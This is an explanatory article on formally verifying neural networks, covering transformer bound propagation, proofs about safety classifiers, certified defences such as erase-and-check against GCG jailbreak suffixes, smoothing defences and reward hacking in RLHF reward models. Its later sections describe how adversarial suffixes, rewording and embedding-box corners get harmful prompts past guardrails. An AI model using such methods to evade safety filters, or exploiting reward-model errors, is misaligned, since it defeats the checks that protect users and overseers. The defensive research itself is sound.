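Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. They reported that proof production succeeded for almost all the aircraft collision-avoidance problems they tried and added little to the running time. The overhead may be much greater for larger searches, because a complete proof needs an entry for every final case, and the search on the quadrotor controller examined more than a billion cases. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would still apply only to the network in exact arithmetic, unless it also accounted for rounding in the deployed network.

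### A verifier largely written by an AI

Whether a verifier can be trusted is a more pressing question for Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people create mainly by telling an AI what they want. It combines several established methods, including bound propagation and MIP solving, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new".

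Its 1,161 counterexamples need no trust in the code, because the organisers ran the network on each of them. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. No tool refuted any of them, although the competition included SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, which researchers designed to expose false proofs. That is a better record than NeuralSAT's or nnenum's. But a false proof would have gone unnoticed if no other tool had found the counterexample. Many of the benchmarks were also public before 2026, so the developers could have corrected errors on those problems without removing similar errors elsewhere. (Stanley Bak, one of the two developers, is also a co-author of the competition report, but the organisers have published the results and the scoring scripts.)

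Even if we knew that all 1,947 proofs were correct, under the same assumptions the formula from the first section would give about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 1,947 proofs is false.

The same reasoning applies to verifiers written by people, and researchers have found bugs in several of them. Someone relying on a particular proof could run a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first. A second verifier helps less if both ignore the same rounding error, as all ten configurations did in two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Who or what wrote Vibecheck would matter much less if it produced proofs that an independent program could check.

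## What changes when the input is text and the network a transformer?

A verifier needs an input region that it can search. In most of the problems so far, the inputs were numbers that could vary continuously, such as pixel values. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. Most language models are also transformers, which multiply together quantities that both depend on the input. The relaxations described earlier handled multiplication only by fixed weights.

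### Too many texts to try

There are finitely many texts of a given length, so one could in principle run the model on all of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 one-token inputs, 2.5 billion two-token inputs and 1.25 × 10^14 three-token inputs. Searching all the one-token inputs is practical, as the section on reward models will show. At a million runs per second, trying every three-token input would take about four years, and trying every four-token input about 200,000 years.

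Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a black-box verifier, which can only run the model and look at its output, needs a number of runs proportional to the number of texts in the worst case. If the verifier certified a model after skipping one text, it would also certify any model that gave the same outputs on the texts it tried but misbehaved on the skipped one.

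This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that can use the model's internal structure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest restricting the search to a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern, and replacing the model with a weighted automaton, which keeps a fixed-length list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads. Because the list never grows, known algorithms can compare two such automata on all strings, however long.

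Agarwal and colleagues show how to convert a transformer with a single attention layer into an automaton. The method fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every possible ending, and the model's output on the combined text in each cell. If the table has a simple enough pattern (that is, a low rank), a small automaton can reproduce it. But with 50,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of at most one token already give 2.5 billion cells, and those of at most two tokens give about 6 × 10^18. Because the table is so large, they have not run the method on a real transformer.

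They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as an automaton's. The test measures the total difference in probability, so a model could pass it and still behave completely differently on rare strings, which may include the worst case.

### Word lists and boxes

Researchers usually define a region they can search by starting from one sentence and limiting how it may change. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues, and separately Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, used lists of allowed replacements for each word or character. If each word of a twenty-word sentence can stay as it is or become one of four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion.

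Both groups avoided trying the versions one by one. A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Jia and colleagues took the smallest box around the embeddings of the allowed words at each position, then used interval propagation to bound the output over all the boxes at once. In the example, a single proof for the boxes would cover all 95 trillion sentences. Huang and colleagues started from the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The hull always fits inside the box.

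Researchers still use convex hulls. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe building one for each token from the embeddings of its synonyms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CROWN, work with whole sentences in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They take five paraphrases of a sentence, all with the same number of tokens, and build a set that contains the embeddings of all five and everything in between.

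### The embedding gap

Suppose "fine" has the embedding (1, 0) and "decent" has (0, 1). The smallest box around them is a square that also contains (1, 1), which could be the embedding of "awful". The convex hull is only the line between the two words, so it excludes "awful". But only the two ends of that line correspond to the words.

This mismatch between vectors and sentences, called the embedding gap, weakens both possible results of a search. If the verifier finds a counterexample at a point that no text produces, running the network there confirms the calculation but doesn't give a text that anyone could type. A proof may not cover the sentences that matter. For example, it can't cover a paraphrase with an extra word, because the region has a fixed number of positions.

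Many verifiers check a region in which every number in the embeddings can change by up to a small radius. Zhang and colleagues found that their radii of 0.001 and 0.002 were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so a proof at these radii covers only the original sentence. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, acknowledge that their regions may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with boxes drawn around real alternatives.

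With a region large enough to contain real alternatives, the specification is more likely to be false. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single content word in a sentence with a synonym, and the next token predicted by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, changed in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases. (A changed prediction isn't always a mistake, since a different word can call for a different continuation.)

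### Bounding a product

The central operation of a transformer is attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To score how much token A should draw from token B, it multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and A's new content is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

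The query and the key both depend on the input, so each score contains products of two uncertain quantities. The running example can show how a verifier bounds such a product. Its two hidden neurons receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, each between −2 and 2. Suppose the network computed z1·z2, which equals x1² − x2². The true minimum over the square is −1. A linear lower bound comes from these steps:

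1. Since z1 and z2 are never below −2, (z1 + 2)(z2 + 2) ≥ 0.
2. Expanding this gives z1·z2 ≥ −2·z1 − 2·z2 − 4.
3. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the right side is −4·x1 − 4, which is lowest at x1 = 1, where it is −8.

Starting from (2 − z1)(2 − z2) ≥ 0 instead gives a second bound, 4·x1 − 4, whose minimum is also −8, at x1 = −1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, gives −4, so either bound alone is worse on this region.

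Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, who introduced linear relaxation for transformers in 2020, always used the first bound. Liu and colleagues combine the two. The larger of two valid lower bounds is also valid, and it equals

first + ReLU(second − first).

This has a bend, but the ReLU is at least α times its input for any α between 0 and 1, as in CROWN. Replacing the ReLU with α times its input gives a mixture of the two bounds, here (8α − 4)x1 − 4. With α = 0.5, the x1 term disappears and the bound is −4, the best that any mixture gives. Liu and colleagues choose each α by optimisation, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

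A faster version of their method sets each α to 0 or 1 by comparing the upper and lower limits of the ReLU's input. By the paper's formulas, however, these limits always have the same size for a product, so the comparison gives no basis for choosing either bound. The improvement that Liu and colleagues report for this version probably comes from how the program breaks ties or from another implementation detail.

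Zhang and colleagues avoid the linear step with a richer description of the possible values. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines the zonotopes mentioned under global robustness as sets in which every point is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In the polynomial version that Zhang and colleagues use, these coefficients can also multiply each other. In the example, the product stays in the form x1² − x2². Both squares lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is −1, which is exact. But each product multiplies the number of terms, so in large networks the method has to merge the smaller ones, which loosens the bounds.

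### Softmax, normalisation and depth

Softmax makes each token's weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 4, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The second and third weights can each fall to 0.063, so bounding the weights separately gives a lower bound of about 0.32 on the weighted average of the values. The true minimum is 0.53, because the two weights can't both be that low. Each is lowest when the other token's score is highest.

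*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this minimum quickly. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so at the minimum, tokens with values below the average have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier sorts the tokens by value and tries each cut-off between the two groups. For a hundred tokens, that takes about a hundred checks instead of 2^100. The method gives the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone, and it raised the share of certified images on several attention models. However, it ignores the relations between scores, which all depend on the same query, and between the scores and the values.

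Transformers also normalise each token's numbers, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a token has only two numbers, a and b, the result is (1, −1) when a is larger and (−1, 1) when b is larger, so a tiny change that crosses a = b flips both outputs. Liu and colleagues train their standard models with a normalisation that leaves out the division. But normalisation also limits how far errors can grow. With d numbers per token, no normalised value can exceed √(d − 1) in size, however loose the earlier bounds were. For GPT-2, where d is 768, this limit is about 28, which is valid but often too loose to help.

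All these errors feed into the next layer, which multiplies uncertain quantities again. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small four-layer transformer by carrying their bounds from layer to layer and trying to certify which token receives the most attention. They succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and in none in the fourth, although an attack changed the answer in only 5% of cases in the third layer and 20% in the fourth.

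### How much of a transformer have verifiers covered?

Reports of verified transformers can refer to anything from a whole small network to a single operation in a large one.

| Network | What may vary | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | every pixel, by up to 1/255 | the whole network |
| Sentiment classifiers with one to six layers | one word's embedding | everything after the embeddings |
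| GPT-2, first layer | all embeddings, by up to 0.002 | which token gets the most attention |
| GPT-2, second layer or predicted token | all embeddings, by up to 0.002 | an estimate, without a strict proof |
| GPT-2, single layers | the layer's input | how well a simpler network imitates part of the layer |

The vision transformers come from the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Each layer has three attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. The networks treat patches of an image as tokens. Pixels are already numbers, so there is no embedding gap, but the many undecided properties of the small vision transformer in the section on branch and bound suggest that attention is just as hard to bound as with text.

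Liu and colleagues tested models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models had up to six layers and included TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 tests, the embedding of a single word could vary. Compared with the method of Shi and colleagues, the optimised bounds certified a radius up to 3.6 times larger on the six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times larger on TinyBERT. The difference was small with one layer, which fits the idea that the errors build up with depth. The optimisation took 34 to 97 times as long. On one set of reviews, the average time for the six-layer model rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

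The largest network in the table is GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In 70.2% of first-layer cases, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within a radius of 0.001 changes the most-attended token. An attack failed to change it in 72.7%, so the true share of cases where it cannot change lies between the two. CROWN certified only 43.5%. These proofs cover only an intermediate step, and a small change in the attention weights could still affect the rest of the model.

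A first-layer proof can still help someone study how the model works. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues used 60 sentences with a repeated name and, at a radius of 0.0005, certified one head on all 60 and the other on only one. However, the second head had detected the repeated name in only 36 of the sentences to begin with.

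For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with one linear formula that is accurate near the original sentence, and add an allowance for the error. To set the allowance, they sample points in the region, take the largest error found, and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A proof would need a proven upper limit on the error, which sampling does not provide. They report that this method certified the most-attended token in 47.9% of second-layer cases at radius 0.001. Carrying strict bounds through the first layer certified none.

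They consider these results sound because the error has a strict limit that is larger than the estimate. But this doesn't show that the estimate is large enough. On the small four-layer transformer, the strict limit was 75 to 2,000 times the estimate, so using it would probably certify very little.

There is also direct evidence that the estimate can fail. With a safety factor of 1.5, an attack changed GPT-2's predicted token in two cases that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2, and the attack found no more failures. Since they chose the new factor to remove those failures, passing the same attack is weak evidence that 2 is high enough. In one test on the four-layer transformer with a factor of 1.5, the method certified 34 of 40 cases, although only 32 had survived the attack. Unless the reported figures contain an error, at least two of those certificates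 were false.

With the factor of 2, the method certified GPT-2's predicted token for 92% of 50 texts at radius 0.001 and for 40% at 0.002. The attack had failed on 96% of the texts at 0.001 and on 90% at 0.002. These percentages are useful estimates of how stable the predictions are.

Ladner and Althoff verify a tool for studying language models. Because a layer's neurons are hard to interpret, researchers train a simpler network to imitate part of the layer, then label its features with terms such as "pathogen" or "workplace". These labels reveal little about the layer if the imitation is poor, so Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the two can differ. They found that imitations of later layers were less accurate. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, because the errors an attack could find also grew. Training with the verifier's bounds reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one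 layer of GPT-2.

These proofs start from activations inside the model. Current verifiers can't track a set of sentences through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff run the model on particular texts and build a new convex hull around the results at each layer. A sentence they didn't run may produce values outside a hull, in which case the proof wouldn't cover it.

### Shorter proofs from internal structure

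For a tiny transformer, one can avoid the embedding gap by covering every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, does this for one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a short list, to prove a lower limit on the share of lists that the model gets right. These models use only attention, without the ReLU layers or normalisation of a full transformer.

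The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. The answer is exact, but each extra position multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof can use the structure of attention. In a one-layer model, the score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions, so the proof can compute the scores for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers once, rather than again for every list. It can then work out the most attention that the smaller numbers could take from the largest one.

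This saves work but can make the limit looser. Suppose 49 draws the most attention away from 50, while 3 does the most damage to the answer when the model attends to it. A short proof may have to allow for a number that does both, even though none exists. Interval propagation loses accuracy for the same reason.

Understanding how the model works can reduce this loss. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test such an understanding. Researchers turn their explanation of the model into a verifier program, and the explanation is good if the proof is short and the proven accuracy is close to the real one. For instance, if attention rises steadily with the size of the number, the verifier can check that pattern and then use it instead of examining every combination. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding does shorten proofs, and that more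 faithful explanations give tighter limits. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how attended tokens affect the output.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. These are the small differences, resembling noise, that remain after an explanation has accounted for the main pattern in the weights. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all add up in the harmful direction, and the effect compounds from one step to the next. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing this assumption with an estimate of how the errors typically combine, which could give more realistic figures but would no longer prove anything about the worst case. Later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Louis Jaburi and colleagues in 2025 also used compact proofs.

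## What has been proved about safety classifiers?

A safety classifier, or guardrail, labels prompts or responses as harmful or acceptable so that a larger system can refuse the harmful ones. Attackers look for inputs it gets wrong, so its worst-case performance matters more than its average performance. Developers mostly test these classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past them.

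The transformer is still the main obstacle to proofs about safety classifiers, so researchers have proved properties of the layers that come after it, or of a procedure wrapped around the whole classifier.

### A proof about the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verify only the last layer. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, its last hidden state x. The last layer computes a weighted sum, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

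z = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The classifier flags a prompt if its score is above a threshold. The input region is a box of hidden states, in which each xi lies between li and ui. Kezins and colleagues draw the box around the hidden states of known harmful prompts and require every point in it to score above the threshold.

The sigmoid always rises, so the lowest score occurs where z is lowest. As in the last step of CROWN, one sets each xi to whichever end of its range makes its term smallest, which is li if wi is positive and ui if wi is negative. Therefore

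lowest z = Σ min(wi·li, wi·ui) + b.

This is interval arithmetic, which is exact here because there is only one layer. Its running time is proportional to d, so it is almost instant even for a model with billions of parameters.

For example, let z = 2·x1 − x2 and let the threshold be 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. Suppose three harmful prompts have the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their z values are 1, 2 and 3, so the classifier flags all of them. The smallest box around them lets x1 and x2 each range from 1 to 3. The lowest z in the box is 2·1 − 3 = −1, at the corner (1, 3), where the score is 0.27. This is below the threshold, so the specification fails even though the classifier is right about every known prompt.

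The three points lie on a diagonal line, so a box rotated to follow that line fits them more closely. Here it shrinks to the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), where the lowest z is 1, so the specification holds. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes this way and rotate the weights to match, which leaves z unchanged. They adapted the idea from *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool that Marco Casadio and colleagues built to turn text problems into verification benchmarks.

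### Why every test failed

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. To draw the boxes they used 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic and benign text. They tried a single box for each classifier, then several smaller boxes around clusters of similar records. Every configuration contained a point that the classifier labels as benign. (They report one verdict for each set of smaller boxes, so it isn't clear whether every box in a set failed.)

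The table shows how the classifiers did on a separate test with 100 harmful and 100 benign records, and the lowest score that any of the 10,000 harmful records received.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful records flagged | Benign records flagged | Lowest score of a known harmful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.003 |

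The last column alone explains the verdicts for the single boxes. Each box contains all the records used to draw it, and at least one of those records scores below the threshold, so the specification is false for any region that contains them all. Because z is linear, its lowest value over the convex hull of the records occurs at one of the records. Running the classifier on all 10,000 records therefore gives the same verdict as verifying the hull. Any further violations in a box are at points that match no known prompt.

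Kezins and colleagues cite the misclassified records as evidence that the verdicts don't come only from loose boxes. They are right about the single boxes, but this also means that ordinary testing had already found the failures. The evidence is less clear for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave out unusual records, which may include the misclassified ones.

Some of the failures may also be due to the labels. In one misclassified record, the prompt is a list of sexist statements and the response is unrelated text about news articles. The correct label depends on whether the classifier is supposed to judge the prompt or the response.

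The violating corner of a box, where every coordinate is at the worst end of its range, may not correspond to any prompt. If each of Llama's 4,096 numbers varied uniformly and independently over its range and all had equal weights, the corner's z would be about 110 standard deviations from the average. Kezins and colleagues can't convert such a point back into text, so they can't produce a new prompt that gets past the classifier.

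The boxes also contain benign records. To measure this, Kezins and colleagues drew each box around 9,900 harmful records, then checked how many of the remaining 100 harmful records and how many of a set of 100 benign records fell inside. GPT-2's box contained 83 of the harmful records, with a precision of 56%. That means it also contained about 65 benign records under the usual definition of precision, or 44 under the definition printed in the paper. A perfect classifier would label those records as benign and so would also fail the specification.

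For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the unseen harmful records, and using several smaller boxes raised this to 28% at most. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. But the number of dimensions may explain much of the result. On any one axis, a new record has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the axes were independent, a new record would fall inside the box 86% of the time for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 44% of the time for Llama, which has 4,096. The GPT-2 estimate is close to the reported 83%. The Llama estimate is still well above 23%, but the rotation may account for some of the difference, because it fits the box's axes to the same records that set its limits.

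### What the probabilities measure

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful hidden states. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so they could calculate exactly what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

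These figures describe the fitted curve, and real prompts may behave differently. BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test records, far more than 55%, and Llama flagged all 100. Either the test records aren't typical of the 10,000 or the curves fit poorly. Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would be simpler and wouldn't depend on the shape of a curve, but the paper doesn't report that count.

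For Llama, a full fit needs far more records than dimensions, so Kezins and colleagues ignored the correlations between coordinates within each bell curve. Ignoring them can change the answer a lot. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal and follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Then z has the same distribution, and about 98% of it is above zero. Treating x1 and x2 as independent raises the standard deviation of z to √5 and lowers the share above zero to 81%.

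The study also used a lower threshold of 0.13, the lowest score among the harmful test records. At that threshold BERT's coverage rose to 100%, but the classifier also flagged 59 of the 100 benign test records. The 100% is rounded, since one known harmful record scored 0.070, which is below the threshold. An attacker needs only one harmful prompt that scores below the threshold, even if such prompts are a tiny share of the distribution.

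### What a positive result would have meant

If a box had passed, the classifier would flag every prompt whose hidden state falls inside it, including prompts that nobody has tried. But checking whether a particular prompt's hidden state falls inside requires running the transformer on that prompt, and computing the score then takes only one more step. The proof would become useful if a second proof showed that every prompt in some set leads into the box, but current verifiers can't prove this for transformers of this size.

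An attacker could also reword a prompt so that its hidden state falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. With Llama's single box, 77% of the unseen harmful records were already outside without any rewording. A classifier that flags every prompt passes on every box, so a positive result would have to come with a measure of how many benign prompts the classifier accepts.

The study covers only toxic text, not requests for weapons or malware. The researchers trained the three classifiers themselves and did not test widely used guardrails such as Meta's Llama Guard or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

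### Boxes around paraphrases

The small text classifiers that supplied almost a third of the 2026 competition's problems come from a benchmark called safeNLP. Its regions are narrower, because each box surrounds different versions of a single sentence. Ladner and colleagues describe how its developers built it:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier has to recognise.
2. Generate versions with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by asking a language model called Vicuna to rephrase the sentence.
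3. Convert every version into a list of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar sentences similar embeddings.
4. Draw the smallest box around these embeddings.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that a small network gives the whole box the correct label.

One of the two datasets contains questions such as "Am I speaking with a person?", which matter because recent European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other contains medical questions where a wrong answer could cause harm. Each dataset has one network, with about 4,200 parameters. The competition used 1,080 boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each.

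α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, left 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, and at least 91 of those belong to the image benchmarks described earlier. It therefore solved at least 962 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems, or 89%. That is a good result for an exact search, but the proof covers only the small network and not Sentence-BERT, which is much larger.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) argue that the share of boxes proved is not enough to judge such a result, because of the embedding gap. They therefore also generate new paraphrases and count how many fall inside the verified regions. When the regions are balls or cubes of a fixed size, making them smaller raises the share proved but lowers the paraphrase count. Boxes drawn around paraphrases did better on both measures because both their size and their shape were more suitable.

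A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase a question about whether the speaker was human, one answer was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If its embedding lies in the region, a proof about that region guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

Training can make the boxes easier to verify. Casadio and colleagues ran the PGD attack inside the boxes and trained the network on the adversarial examples it found. This worked better than ordinary adversarial training, and the safeNLP networks use the same method. Kezins and colleagues trained their classifiers only on labelled examples, so the classifiers were not trained to label the empty corners of a box correctly.

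### Checking every shortened prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee about text itself. They were responding to an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request until a language model complies. Their defence, erase-and-check, uses an existing safety classifier as a filter:

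1. Run the filter on the prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on a prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased from the end, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful prompt P, then erase-and-check also flags P followed by any d or fewer extra tokens, because one of the versions it checks is P itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible suffixes of twenty tokens. The method covers them all with 21 runs of the filter, because it searches exhaustively over the number of tokens to erase rather than over the suffixes themselves. It uses only the filter's output, so the filter can be a transformer of any size.

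The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 prompts, and one based on DistilBERT, a smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 test prompts. A twelve-token GCG suffix got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter when it was used without erase-and-check, but no suffix of up to d tokens can get any of the 120 past the same filter with erase-and-check.

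The guarantee applies only to prompts that the filter recognises in their original form. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or hides it in a story, because then no shortened version of the prompt equals the original. Kumar and colleagues leave such attacks, which change the harmful prompt itself, to future work.

### The cost of the guarantee

Erase-and-check can also handle tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but must then check many more versions. The table gives the numbers for a 40-token prompt.

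| Attack covered | Up to 6 added tokens | Up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the end | 7 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | 4.6 million | about 620 billion |

On one graphics processor, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt when erasing a block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds when erasing up to six separate tokens. The safe prompts in this test averaged 14 tokens, so most ran out of tokens to erase well before the limit of 30, and longer prompts would take more time.

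Each extra check is another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. Erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question about building a bomb, which the filter would flag, so erase-and-check has to flag the original too. It can't distinguish a last word that belongs to the question from one that an attacker added.

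In the tests with tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens, and the DistilBERT version accepted 98%. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples cover subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones would be a harder test. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of safe prompts and told Llama 2 to treat short, incomplete requests as harmless.

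Faster versions of the defence give up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. Another version, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score, caught 94% after nine rounds. However, these attacks targeted the filter alone, and an attacker who knew about the faster defence might do better.

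### Guarantees based on a vote

Much of the later work uses smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the results. Kumar and colleagues had earlier compared erase-and-check with a voting version of their method. A suffix of k tokens adds k versions that the attacker can influence, so if a majority must be flagged as harmful, the guarantee can cover at most d/2 tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers d because it needs only one flagged version.

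Smoothing can cover replaced tokens as well as added ones. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of a prompt and randomly delete tokens from the part that an attacker can change. Suppose that part has 40 tokens and each copy keeps 10 of them. If the attacker replaces one token, 25% of the copies contain it, so the vote across copies can shift by at most 25 percentage points. If the model refused 80% of the copies before the replacement, it would still refuse at least 55%, which is a majority. Two replaced tokens can affect 44% of the copies, which could be enough to overturn the vote.

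Cheng and colleagues also train the model to cope with the missing tokens. They report that their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, so it is not a proven upper bound.

Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt, and its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from two known attacks, GCG and PAIR. This guarantee is more realistic,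 but a new attack that tolerates more changes could break the assumption.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and adds a second stage intended to repair some of the harm that random changes do to ordinary prompts. Like erase-and-check, the defence needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with models that are only available online.

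## What can be proved about learned reward models?

A reward model is a network, usually a transformer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to write responses that score highly. If a bad response has a high score, this training tends to make the language model more likely to write it. Training can therefore find a reward model's mistakes without an attacker, while a mistake in a safety classifier does little harm until an attacker finds it.

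People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. Under the usual formula, if one response scores s points more than another, people should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 73% for a lead of one point. But people can compare only a tiny share of possible responses, so the model extrapolates the scores of the rest. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual consequence, reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising as training continues while the true quality levels off or falls.

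### A perfect search with a bad result

Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 3. Its true value is x when x ≤ 1 and 2 − x when x > 1, so it peaks at 1 when x = 1. The training data cover only inputs from 0 to 1, which the learned reward, ReLU(x), fits perfectly.

A solver that maximises the learned reward over x from 0 to 3 returns x = 3. The neuron is active over the whole range, so the search needs no case split, and the optimality gap is zero. The score at x = 3 is 3, but the true value is −1, the lowest in the range. If the search covers only the data range, from 0 to 1, the same solver returns x = 1, where the score and the true value are both 1.

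Both searches are perfect, but the first gives a bad answer because the encoding doesn't represent the true value. Given a formula for the true value, the solver could search for the error directly, but nobody has such a formula for human preferences. In this example, the true value is x − 2·ReLU(x − 1), so the learned reward is too high by 2·ReLU(x − 1). That error reaches its maximum of 4 at x = 3, which is also the input with the highest score.

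A weaker search can give a better result. A gradient search that starts at x = 0.5 and takes five steps of 0.1 ends at x = 1, the true optimum. After ten steps it reaches x = 1.5, where the score is higher but the true value is back to 0.5. Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from familiar inputs. With a penalty of (x − 0.5)², the penalized score is highest at x = 1. With a quarter of that penalty, it is highest at x = 2.5, where the true value is −0.5. Choosing the right penalty takes some knowledge of the true value.

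In RLHF, the penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's responses have shifted from those of the original model. With perfect optimisation, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), so a small error in the score can have a large effect. Ono and colleagues use β = 0.01 in some of their tests. At that setting, if a response's score is 0.1 too high, perfect optimisation would make it about 22,000 times more likely, relative to other responses, than it should be. Real training stops far short of this.

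### Scoring every one-token reply

When replies are very short, one can search a real reward model exhaustively by running it on every possible reply. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) with ten publicly available reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 language models and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and each model scored every token in its vocabulary as the reply. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so the search took about 1.8 million runs across the ten models.

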